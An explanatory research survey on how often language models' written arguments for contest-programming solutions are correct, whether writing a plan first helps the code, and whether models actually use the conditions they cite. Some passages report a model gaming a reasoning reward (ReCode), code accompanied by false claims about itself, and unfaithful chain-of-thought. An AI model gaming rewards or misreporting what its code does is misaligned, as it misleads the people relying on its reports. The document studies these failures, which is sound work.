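The three programs that failed despite a correct editorial either ran too slowly or crashed. Of the seven wrong editorials, five described an algorithm that can't solve the problem. The other two described methods that give correct outputs but take too long. These two count as wrong under the contest's rules, although an argument that their outputs are correct could be valid.

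No program passed after a wrong editorial, but this result is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the prompt told the model to follow the editorial exactly, so a wrong plan would normally lead to a wrong program. A model that writes its explanation after the program doesn't have this constraint. Second, there were only seven wrong editorials. Even if a quarter of wrong editorials led to passing programs, all seven programs would fail about 13% of the time. The researchers also had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge the editorials from all 19 models in the study, and a small share of the programs passed despite an editorial it marked as wrong. Some of these may be Gemini's mistakes, since it agreed with the expert on only 18 of the 22.

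The prompt for the editorials asked the models to explain why the solution is correct, but the expert judged only whether the method described would solve the problem within the limits. A correct algorithm with a faulty proof would have counted as right, so the table is good evidence about the models' plans but weaker evidence about their proofs.

According to the annotations, 21 of the 22 editorials had no wrong or missing crucial detail about the task. The exception is R1's editorial for the problem Chained Maimai Slides. In that problem, a chain is a series of slides between buttons, where each slide starts at the button where the previous one ended and the final slide returns to the first button. R1 added that the chosen slides must form an *Eulerian* subgraph, which it explained as having equally many slides into and out of every button. The researchers say R1 invented this constraint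 and that it rules out valid solutions made of several separate loops. The expert judged the plan completely wrong, and the program crashed.

That explanation doesn't quite fit the line it refers to, because two separate loops also have as many slides into each button as out of it. The invented condition is probably that all the chosen slides must be connected, which is part of the usual meaning of "Eulerian" and would exclude two separate loops.

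A proof can also go wrong by adding a restriction on the allowed solutions that the task neither states nor implies. Every line may be valid, but the proof shows only that the answer is the best among solutions that meet the restriction, and a better one may lie outside it. Dropping a condition has the opposite effect, because the proof then claims too much. Checking that the proof uses every decisive condition won't reveal an added one, so a reader also needs to check that every condition in the proof comes from the task or follows from it.

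Both models also dropped a condition, and it did no harm. In a problem about a company's hierarchy, a line in the input section guarantees that every boss has a smaller number than the people below. Neither editorial mentions this. The expert still judged both methods correct and remarked that the solution doesn't rely on the numbering. In this report's terms, the condition wasn't decisive for the methods the models chose. (GPT-5's program passed, and R1's was too slow.)

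The figure of 21 out of 22 probably overstates how carefully the models handled conditions. One problem, about seating arts and computing students, allows only a constrained shift of the students, but R1's editorial let them move freely and rearranged the whole row. The expert commented that R1 misunderstood the task here and judged the plan completely wrong, but recorded the misreading as minor, not as a wrong crucial detail. In another problem, every value lies between 1 and 500. The official solution uses this limit to make each operation fast, but R1's solution didn't, and its program ran out of time. So of R1's five wrong editorials, one invented a condition, one loosened a condition, and one failed to use a condition it needed for speed.

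GPT-5's two failures were gaps in the plan. In the tree problem, it counted from the root but not towards the leaves. In the seating problem, it paired different neighbours greedily from left to right, and the expert objected that choosing arbitrarily between the two possible orders of a pair can lead to a longer arrangement. R1 made a similar error in problem 2046B. In both cases, the model needed an exchange argument to justify the greedy choice, and none was available.

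Naming the right technique was weak evidence that an editorial was correct. On the tree problem, GPT-5's editorial had the same technique labels as the official solution but was wrong. On the company problem, both models' labels differed from the official ones, but both methods were correct.

### Contest results since then

All of these gradings concern models from 2024 and 2025, and solve rates have risen a great deal. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals. A month later, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 403 informatics olympiad tasks in *LiveOIBench*. GPT-5 solved 63% of them, counting the best of eight attempts, and on average scored higher than 82% of the human contestants. DeepSeek R1 solved 29%.

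*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports newer results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to R1 with publicly available weights. With one attempt per problem, it earned 56.8% of the points on the 2025 IOI tasks and solved 69.6% of the 2025 ICPC problems and 78.2% of LiveCodeBench Pro. R1 had solved 56.3% of LiveCodeBench Pro's easy tier alone, though the two evaluations may not have used the same problems.

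In mid-2026, the score-tracking website Codesota listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at a rating of 2887 on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 2092 for o4-mini. The list is only a rough guide, since it puts R1 at 1161, well below the 1442 in the original paper. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), which covers a separate, older and easier benchmark, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on September 1, with 90.52%.

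High scores on one set of tasks don't carry over fully to harder ones. *BenchEvolver* (2026) used models to turn LiveCodeBench problems that current models mostly solve into more difficult variants. On the hard problems, the tested models' average solve rate fell from 87.0% to 45.7%. GPT-5.4 went from 94.8% to 49.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 83.7% to 23.2%. The drop shows that a model that almost never fails on a familiar benchmark can still produce many wrong solutions on the next one, along with whatever arguments it gives for them. It doesn't prove that the models had merely memorised the originals, because the variants are meant to be harder.

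### From solve rates to wrong rationales

The more tasks a model solves, the fewer wrong rationales can accompany its failed programs. A model that solves 55 of 100 tasks, about the share in the 22-editorial study, can have at most 45 such rationales, and a model that solves 90 can have at most 10. A higher solve rate does not limit wrong rationales for passing programs in this way. Suppose that seven in ten failed programs come with a wrong rationale, as in that study, and that one in ten passing programs does too. The second figure is hypothetical, because none of these studies measured it for proofs.

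| Wrong rationales per 100 tasks | Model solves 55 | Model solves 90 |
|---|---|---|
| With a failed program | 31.5 | 7 |
| With a passing program | 5.5 | 9 |
| Total | 37 | 16 |

Under these assumptions, the better model gives fewer than half as many wrong rationales, but more than half of them come with working code, so tests would not expose them. The share of wrong rationales among passing programs may well fall as models improve, as o1-preview's lower counts in Zurich suggest. But o1-preview's 92% also shows that a model can get high marks and still leave gaps in its arguments. To measure the share, experts would have to read both passing and failing answers and judge the argument separately from the algorithm.

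Solve rates also don't show why the remaining failures happen. Stronger models might fail mainly on the hardest problems because they can't find the right idea, or they might have the right idea and run out of time. In the Singapore contest, a wrong editorial caused two of GPT-5's three failures and five of R1's seven. These shares are nearly the same, but one different verdict on GPT-5 would change its share by 33 percentage points.

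*InteractBench* (2026) provides newer evidence from a much larger set. Li, Shen and colleagues tested 16 model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 322 interactive problems. Errors of algorithmic logic were still the most common cause of failure, ahead of breaking the rules for communicating with the judge or sending too many queries. However, their software assigned causes automatically from how each run ended, and counted a wrong answer as an error of algorithmic logic. A program with a sound strategy and a misplaced index would be counted the same as one with no valid strategy.

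## Whether writing the argument first improves the code

A language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so an argument can change the program only if it comes first. In the Singapore contest, every wrong editorial was followed by a failing program, but the editorials may not have caused the failures. The problems might have been too hard for the model even without an editorial. To test whether the argument makes a difference, researchers have models solve the same problems with and without one.

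### A plan and proof before the code

In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming*, Jha and Jha gave 315 Codeforces problems to GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026). They chose 15 problems for each combination of seven topics and three difficulty levels. One prompt asked for Python code and forbade explanations. The other began, "First, write a detailed algorithmic plan and mathematical proof of your approach," then asked for the code. They ran each program on at most three public tests and accepted it if it gave the expected output.

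| | Code only | Proof first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: accepted | 145 (46.0%) | 116 (36.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: accepted | 196 (62.2%) | 200 (63.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: compile errors | 9 | 31 |

Claude's gain of four problems could easily be luck, but GPT-4o's loss of 29 probably isn't. If the two runs were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty.

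Jha and Jha attribute the loss to what they call context poisoning. They write that when GPT-4o has to justify a greedy method, it often invents a false rule, and the false proof then seems to lead the model to write code that follows the rule. For example, a model that has "proved" that the most valuable meeting should always come first will probably write a program that sorts meetings by value, when it might have written a working program without the proof.

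The error counts support part of this account. With the proof prompt, GPT-4o gave 183 wrong answers. Without it, GPT-4o failed on only 170 problems in total, so the proof prompt added at least 13 wrong answers, and crashes and syntax errors can't explain the whole loss.

The evidence that false proofs were to blame is much weaker. Jha and Jha print no example of a false proof followed by matching code. They say that performance fell most on greedy problems, but their table of results by topic covers only the proof-first prompt, so readers can't tell whether it fell more there than on other topics. In that table GPT-4o does worst on greedy problems, solving 13 of 45, but it solves only two more on graphs. They give a code-only result for just one combination of topic and level, hard mathematics, where GPT-4o solved four of 15 problems with the code-only prompt and two with the proof-first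 prompt.

That result suggests another explanation, which is that asking for a proof may have moved GPT-4o from slow, correct methods to fast, wrong ones. Jha and Jha report that GPT-4o's code-only solutions in hard mathematics relied on brute force instead of derivation. Brute force is often easy to get right but slow, and public tests tend to be small enough for a slow program to pass. Under the proof prompt, the two models together exceeded the time limit only once. If so, the argument still changed the code, but some of the code-only programs would have failed a full set of tests.

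The problems were also old enough to have been in both models' training data. GPT-4o may have remembered some solutions, and writing a proof first may have kept it from reproducing them. Jha and Jha acknowledge that they measured recall and reasoning together.

Claude's main difficulty was fitting the argument and the code into 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. It often used more than 1,000 tokens before starting the program, and some answers broke off before the end. Among the programs that compiled, Jha and Jha accepted 196 of 306 (64%) with the code-only prompt and 200 of 284 (70%) with the proof prompt. The proof may have helped Claude more than the totals suggest. But if the answers with compile errors were mostly for hard problems, leaving them out would raise the second percentage even if the proof did not help.

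A larger token allowance doesn't always solve this. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven small reasoning models with 32,000 tokens per task. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the attempts ran out of tokens before producing any code, usually because the model was repeating itself. In such cases a model can score better without reasoning because it gets as far as writing a program.

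### The model's own editorial and an expert's

*Idea First, Code Later*, by Hadhoud and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with stronger tests. It used 83 problems from seven contests, with the full official test sets. For each problem, each of 19 models wrote one C++ program from the problem alone, one after writing its own editorial, and one after reading an expert's editorial.

| Share of problems solved | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial |
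|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |

The expert's editorial helped all 19 models. The models' own editorials made almost no difference on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Eight improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. With its own editorial, GPT-4o solved three problems instead of six. Jha and Jha's experiment found a change in the same direction, but a difference of three problems is too small to confirm their result.

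An expert's editorial contains both a method and the reasons it works. A model could use only the method, so the gain of 14.5 percentage points doesn't show that reading a proof helps. Jha and Jha's prompt asks for a plan and a proof together, so it has the same limitation. Neither study included a third version with only the plan, which would be needed to test the effect of the proof.

Even with a correct editorial, GPT-5 failed on 14 of the 83 problems, and the average model failed on more than half. These failures come from turning the method into a program, so a better argument wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

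o3's loss of five problems may have little to do with its arguments. Across the whole experiment, 91 answers contained no C++ program at all. Some were refusals, some stopped just before the code, and some were in another language. Most came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If o3 gave more such answers after writing an editorial, its score would fall even if all its editorials were correct.

### Why DeepSeek R1 is an awkward case

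Reasoning models such as R1, o3 and GPT-5 work through a problem before they give their visible answer, even when they aren't asked for an editorial. Asking for one should therefore change less for them than for GPT-4o, which otherwise goes straight to the code. GPT-5's gain of one problem fits this expectation, but R1's gain of 14 doesn't, since it was the largest of any model.

R1 may have improved because it reasoned twice, once to write the editorial and again to write the program. The extra reasoning may have helped more than the editorial itself. But the other reasoning models also reasoned twice, and most of them improved little or did worse.

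R1 also solved two more problems with its own editorials than with the experts', although the experts' were the reference solutions. Two problems mean little, but the breakdown by difficulty is informative:

| R1, problems solved | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 26 | 16 | 23 | 17 |
| Middle 28 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Hardest 29 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The experts wrote for contestants and left out steps that contestants would know, while the models wrote longer editorials that spelled those steps out. On easy problems, R1 may already have had the right idea and benefited from the detail. On the middle group, it may more often have needed an idea it couldn't find, which the expert supplied. This is only a guess from small numbers, but it would explain how a correct editorial can help R1 less than one it wrote itself.

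R1 also affects the average. Without it, the other 18 models lost about one percentage point by writing their own editorials first.

### Whether the code follows a wrong plan

Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a subtly wrong editorial can lock a model into a flawed plan. The programs' failures fit this. When Gemini 3 Pro judged an editorial's algorithm to be wrong, the program usually gave wrong answers. When it judged the algorithm correct but slow, the program was much more likely to run out of time. But the models were told to follow the editorial exactly, so these results partly measure how closely they followed that instruction.

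Three models also wrote programs from stronger models' editorials instead of their own, which changed the plan but kept the programmer and the problem the same. Each programmer did at least as well with another model's editorial as with its own, and often much better.

In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues tested the idea again in November 2026 with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and two DeepSeek models. They used 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025. For each problem, a model wrote three short plans, and every programmer received the same three. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

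| Program written by | No plan | Plan by GPT-5.6-Sol | Plan by V4.1-Flash | Plan by V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71% | 66.86% | 64.95% | 60.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14% | 72.95% | 56.57% | 56.57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.71% | 72.19% | 53.90% | 50.67% |

The top row is the best evidence that a poor plan can damage code. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 115 problems with no plan and an average of 105 with V4-Pro's plans, even though it had the full problem statement each time and could have ignored the plan. Wang and colleagues list its input as the task, one plan and an instruction about the output, and don't mention telling it to follow the plan exactly.

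Wang and colleagues tested 14 models with their own plans on LiveCodeBench, and six improved while eight got worse. All 15 models that were given GPT-5.6-Sol's plans improved. Both DeepSeek models did worse with their own plans than with none, and much better with GPT-5.6-Sol's. These results closely match what Hadhoud and colleagues found with older models, where a good plan from another source helped almost every model, but a self-written plan helped some and hurt others.

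These plans did not include proofs, however. Wang and colleagues told the models to write numbered steps, with no deliberation or alternatives. They also switched off the models' thinking mode where they could, so the results may not carry over to models that think at length before they plan.

A good plan doesn't guarantee good code either. One problem requires adding up the smallest and largest elements of every selection of at most k numbers from a list. Qwen3-8B's plan was to sort the list and count how many selections have each number as their smallest or largest, which avoids listing the selections. Qwen3-8B wrote an incorrect program from this plan, but Ministral-3-8B wrote a correct one. When Ministral wrote its own plan, it chose a different method and failed.

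### A condition lost in the pseudocode

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a plan and program that show how a condition missing from the plan can end up missing from the program too. The program is given a list of tasks, each with a start time and a processing time, and should choose the shortest first when several are waiting.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pseudocode puts every task into a queue ordered by processing time and then removes them one by one. Both the pseudocode and the program ignore start times. Suppose task 0 arrives at time 0 and takes 5 units, and task 1 arrives at time 1 and takes 1 unit. Only task 0 is available at first, so the right order is 0, 1, but the program returns 1, 0.

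The first program faithfully follows a wrong plan. Liu and colleagues then capitalized some letters in the task description, without changing its meaning. This time the pseudocode considered only tasks that had already arrived, the condition missing before. The code includes this check but fails to carry out the better plan because, as printed, it never removes a finished task from the list and would run forever.

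Liu and colleagues measured the effect of writing pseudocode before code. On 210 mostly hard Python problems, it lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 55.2% to 49.0% and GPT-5-nano's from 21.9% to 17.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained slightly, from 26.2% to 27.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5 models already plan internally, so requiring a written plan repeats that work and adds chances for error. This is plausible, but they couldn't observe the internal planning. A statistical test across all their comparisons found no significant overall difference between prompts with and without the pseudocode step (p = 0.705).

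The wording of the request can also matter. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025), adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the average score from 54.10% to 52.03%. The researchers often found invented logic or unnecessary restrictions in the outputs, much like R1's invented Eulerian condition. By contrast, *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) reports a 15.31% improvement from a separate planning step. Revising the plan twice before coding raised the score further, to 48.65%. Revision gives the model a chance to remove an error before the code depends on it, which the single-pass prompts don't offer.

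### Rewarding sound reasoning during training

If a model's arguments are unreliable, developers can try to train it to write better ones. The usual training for code gives a model the same reward for a program that passes the tests, whether the argument it wrote beforehand was good or bad.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCode*, added a reward for the reasoning. They first had a model write reasoning for programming problems and then produce better and worse versions of it. The worse versions contained planted flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. From these pairs they trained a second model to score reasoning between 0 and 1. During the main training, each answer earned:

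- 1 point for using the required format
- 1 point if the program passed all the tests
- the reasoning score, but only if the program passed

ReCode gives a failing program no points for its reasoning, so a failing program whose reasoning scores 0.9 earns only 1. If the reasoning score were always added, that program would earn 1.9, almost as much as a passing program with worthless reasoning. When Fan and colleagues tried always adding it, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while the programs stopped improving. The model had apparently learned to write reasoning that scored well, whether or not it led to working code.

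With the rule in place, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score over several benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% after training with test results alone. Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task about perfect squares. The model trained only with test results didn't consider negative numbers in its reasoning, and its program passed the basic tests but failed a stricter set. The ReCode model dealt with negative inputs at the start.

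When every attempt at a problem passes the tests, training on test results alone cannot distinguish them, but ReCode's reward can still favour the attempt with the better argument.

However, the scorer picked the sounder reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 pairs that people had checked, when guessing would give 50%. Training still went less well when Fan and colleagues replaced it with a general-purpose scorer, so it seems to have contributed something the replacement didn't. But they tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They measured the result mainly by whether programs passed, and had no experts grade the trained model's arguments. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that rewarding reasoning can improve a small model's code, but much weaker evidence that the model's arguments became valid more often.

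## Whether the model used the condition it cites

Even a model trained to write sound arguments may cite a condition that played no part in its choice of method. One can find out whether the condition mattered by changing it and checking whether the model's choice of method changes, but not by reading the argument alone.

This gives "understanding a constraint" a testable meaning. When the constraint changes, the model should change the parts of its algorithm and argument that depend on it and leave the rest as it was.

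### The sliding window with negative numbers

Suppose a model has solved the sliding-window task for positive numbers, and a tester then changes the range of values to allow negative ones. The plain window now fails on some lists, and the model could respond in several ways:

| Code for the altered task | Argument | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain window | Still relies on all numbers being positive | The model recited a familiar answer |
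| Plain window | Mentions negative numbers but claims that the window works | The model read the condition but missed what depends on it |
| Queue of starting points | Still relies on all numbers being positive | The change affected the code, but the explanation is a stock phrase |
| Queue of starting points | Explains that dropping a number can raise the sum | The change affected both |
| None | Asks whether the new range is a misprint | The model noticed the change but hasn't shown that it can handle it |

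Unchanged code can be correct. The queue also works for positive numbers, so a model may use it for both versions. The code then doesn't need the numbers to be positive, and citing that condition adds nothing to the model's argument.

A correct queue with a correct argument is the best result, but the version with negative numbers is itself a standard exercise, so the model may have recalled a second solution without adapting the first. A stronger test uses two less familiar variants that differ by one word, only one of which requires new code. In one variant, all the numbers are positive except the last, which may be negative. The plain window still works, because leaving out a negative last number makes a run shorter and its sum larger. In the other, only the *first* number may be negative. On [−5, 4, 3] with K = 7, the window's sum goes from −5 to −1 to 2, so the program finds no run,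 although 4 + 3 = 7. Skipping a negative first number fixes this.

### Contest problems with a changed condition

In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) applied the same idea to 300 contest problems. They changed each problem in one or more of ten ways, such as raising the input size, adding updates between queries, allowing negative weights, or adding a rule that breaks a greedy method's exchange argument. They kept a variant only if the original reference solution failed on it and a new solution agreed with a brute-force program on at least 1,000 small inputs. This left 598 variants.

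One of them alters the problem of fitting as many meetings as possible into a room. Each meeting now has a type, and the timetable may switch types only a limited number of times. In the old exchange argument, the meeting swapped in still fits the slot, but its type may differ from its neighbours', so the swap can add two switches and exceed the limit. The new solution must track the best timetable for each number of switches used so far.

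| | Original problems solved | Altered problems solved | Wrong programs that reuse the old algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| Average of five older models | 85.1% | 53.6% | 12.8% |

Reciting the old solution explains only part of these drops. GPT-5.4 failed on 44.2% of the altered problems, and 19.2% of those failures reused the old algorithm. That comes to about 8.5 in every 100 attempts, while the score fell by 36.5 points. Even if the automatic check missed half of the recited solutions, they would account for less than half of the fall. Many of the variants are harder than the originals because they need a faster method or a more elaborate data structure.

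The check may well miss some programs that use the old algorithm. It found that algorithm in 19.7% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but when Song and colleagues classified 400 of GPT-4o's failures by hand, they attributed 42.3% to the old solution. The samples are also small. The two newer models attempted 52 problems each, and the researchers fully verified the five older models on only 11. GPT-4o's score on altered problems is 50.0% in one table and 72.7% in another.

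In another experiment, the model saw the original problem alongside the altered one. GPT-5.4 then solved 70.7% of the altered problems, but the share of its wrong programs that reused the old algorithm rose to 27.5%. That share rose because other kinds of failure became rarer. The number of wrong programs that reused the old algorithm barely changed, at about 8 in every 100 attempts, although Song and colleagues warn that an example can anchor a model to the old solution.

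A recited solution can also pass the tests. In one variant, the program must choose the items with the highest total value that fit in a bag. The programs passed every test but used a greedy rule that takes the items with the highest value per kilogram first. If the bag holds 10 kg and the choice is between one 6 kg item worth 7 and two 5 kg items worth 5 each, the rule takes the 6 kg item and has no room for another, although the two lighter items are worth 10 together. Pass rates on altered problems can therefore miss some of the errors these problems are meant to expose.

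### Pairs of easy and hard problems

A small change in a condition can make an easy problem very hard. Suppose a program must colour the points of a network so that no two neighbours have the same colour. With two colours, choosing a colour for one point determines the colour of each of its neighbours, so a single pass through a connected network either colours it or shows that no colouring exists. With three colours, each neighbour can still take either of two colours, and no known method is fast on every network.

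Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues built 12 pairs of this kind and wrote many versions of each (*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all the two-colour versions but only 52.4% of the three-colour ones. Across the 12 pairs, it solved 94.4% on the easy side and 68.4% on the hard side. All twelve models together averaged 63.8% on the easy side and 35.4% on the hard side.

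The largest group of failures on the hard side, 44.1%, was programs that crashed, nearly half of them because the code was malformed or cut short. If models were mainly applying the easy method to the hard problem, most failing programs would be expected to run normally and give wrong answers. Allowing ten times as long raised the average only from 28.5% to 31.9%. The hard side also requires more complicated programs, so the gap between the sides is weak evidence of recitation.

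The researchers' other change, which is more informative, was to rewrite the statements to remove textbook cues without changing the answers or the underlying difficulty. Scores fell by 29.6 points on the easy side and 19.5 on the hard side. No condition had changed, so the models depended partly on familiar wording. However, Sayeedi and colleagues had selected rewrites that a panel of other models got wrong. The rewritten statements also average 378 words, which could make them harder for a human reader too.

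### Altered problems in mathematics, 2025

Mathematical versions of the test came earlier. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues had twelve PhD students write two slightly edited versions of each of 279 competition problems. The original method still worked on one version, which might differ only in a number, but failed on the other. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the versions where the method still worked and 78.5% of those where it failed. The versions where the method still worked are a useful control, because they show that unfamiliar numbers alone didn't lower o1-mini's score.

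In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The original problem is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must therefore sit together, and answered 1/12 again. That inference is correct, but it omits the requirement that the second presenter sit in the middle. Each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle, so the correct answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36.

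Claude solved this problem in ten of twenty attempts, so one failure doesn't prove that a model can't use the condition. Three of the ten failures repeated the old reasoning. Across the benchmark, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 failures per model and attributed about eight of o1-mini's (40%) and about five of Claude's (25%) to memorised methods, so both percentages are based on few cases.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found much larger drops on easier problems. They collected 158 pairs of short puzzles in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level, with as few words as possible changed between the original and the altered version. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. DeepSeek R1 solved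 86.5% of the originals and 22.7% of the altered puzzles. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%.

A model might have taken the new wording for a misprint and answered the usual question. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and instructed them to follow the literal wording. R1's score rose only to 26.3%, while o1's rose to 41.0%. This instruction is an imperfect control because 32 of the altered puzzles have no solution, and a model told that a problem is correct may reasonably assume that it has one.

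### Conditions that are missing or contradictory

Programming requests can also be impossible or leave out something essential. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 rewrite tasks from two standard benchmarks to make them incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous. One rewrite removed the word "triangular" from a request for the volume of a triangular prism. The resulting program took the area of the base as input, whereas the original task required the program to calculate it.

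Scores fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, but the tests still checked for the original task, and a human programmer couldn't have recovered the missing word either. Whether the models could notice the problem is more relevant. When Larbi and colleagues asked the models to tell clear descriptions from unclear ones, the models scored between −0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

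Some requests contain a contradiction that no extra information can resolve. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) includes one about two locks, A and B, which stop parts of a program from interfering with each other. The request requires every part to take the locks in the same order, but also requires one part to take A first and another to take B first. A sound answer has to point out that these requirements conflict.

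The 17 models tested all have publicly available weights. On impossible algorithms, contradictory demands and similar requests, models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote unfounded code 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. All 17 together wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable control requests, so the larger models weren't simply refusing more of everything.

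Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested more recent models on mechanics problems rather than code. They wrote 30 pairs of problems, each with a solvable version and a version made impossible by changing one fact. Models had to end their answers with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them about flaws.

| | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 |
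|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 each |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 |

The model that solved more problems wasn't necessarily better at checking. GPT-5.5 rejected four times as many impossible problems as Opus 4.8, but on a separate set of 25 solvable problems, it solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19.

In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The given loads would lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version of the problem includes a gauge reading showing that the end moved down 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and rejected the problem. Sonnet 5 treated the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Claude Fable 5.1 explained that the reading was inconsistent, solved the problem without it, and reported "solved".

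Fable's response was typical of the newer models that sometimes failed. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 then answered a corrected problem. A person reading the whole reply would learn what was wrong, but software that reads only the status would miss it. The explanations were more accurate than the verdicts, which is the opposite of the usual worry about fluent rationales.

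### Explanations that don't match the code

A more basic failure is an explanation that describes a different program from the one it accompanies. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) produced an extreme case in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. They trained small models to explain a program in prose and then make structured claims about it, such as its running time and whether it is correct. They also added a training signal to make the models' hidden states (the numbers they compute internally while processing text) carry the right information about the program.

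With the extra training, a simple classifier that read the hidden states could identify the class of algorithm in 99.0% of cases, compared with 13.4% without it. In a simpler version with three claims per program, the model's structured claims were all correct, but its prose gave the right running time in only about 18% of the reviewed cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. For example, one program was a selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and takes about n² steps on a list of n numbers. The model wrote that the program "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" in about n steps, although the structured claim in the same output correctly gave n².

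This result doesn't carry over directly to current models. The prose came from versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models today. More importantly, Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the prose on explanations paired with the wrong programs, so they built much of the mismatch into the experiment. When they increased the weight of the extra signal up to 10,000-fold, the prose got no better. The experiment shows that a model can hold the right information internally, and even state it in one part of its answer, while another part contradicts it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

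Dasu and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use. In 43% of the unfounded answers in their study, the code could compile and run, and the only error was a false claim about it in a comment, a name or the accompanying text. One request asks for a program that counts the distinct values in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory, which is impossible. A program could store every distinct value, count them correctly, and include a comment saying that its memory use is constant. It would pass tests of its output, and the false claim would be noticed only when it ran out of memory. The requests were designed to provoke such answers, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary tasks.

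### Explanations and the process behind the answer

It is harder to check whether an explanation is faithful to the process that produced the answer, because researchers can't easily interpret that process. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that they usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. The study found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions that contained no planted misleading hints. Models that think at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so.

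Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same whichever change is made, the model probably didn't need the written steps to produce it. The results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a measurement on one kind of question may not hold for another.

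For the sliding window, a tester could delete "since all numbers are positive" from a model's working and ask for the code again. If the model still writes a window, it didn't need the sentence, but it might still have needed the condition, which it can read in the task. Replacing the sentence with "some numbers are negative" has a similar problem, since a careful model would notice that this contradicts the task and ignore it. Editing the reasoning only tests whether the sentence mattered, so the tester also has to alter the task to find out whether the condition did. A claim that the model wrote a window because of the reason it gave needs support from both tests.

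Mentioning a condition is weak evidence that the model used it, because the model may only be repeating the task description. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,150 pieces of reasoning from five small open models. Identifying constraints was a frequent step, which they attribute to how often the task descriptions specify types and ranges of values.

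*Lie to Me* cites research suggesting that a model's private working may be more faithful than the explanation it shows to users. If that holds for code, the closing rationale that a programmer normally reads is the less reliable guide to how the model chose its method.

### Recall or understanding

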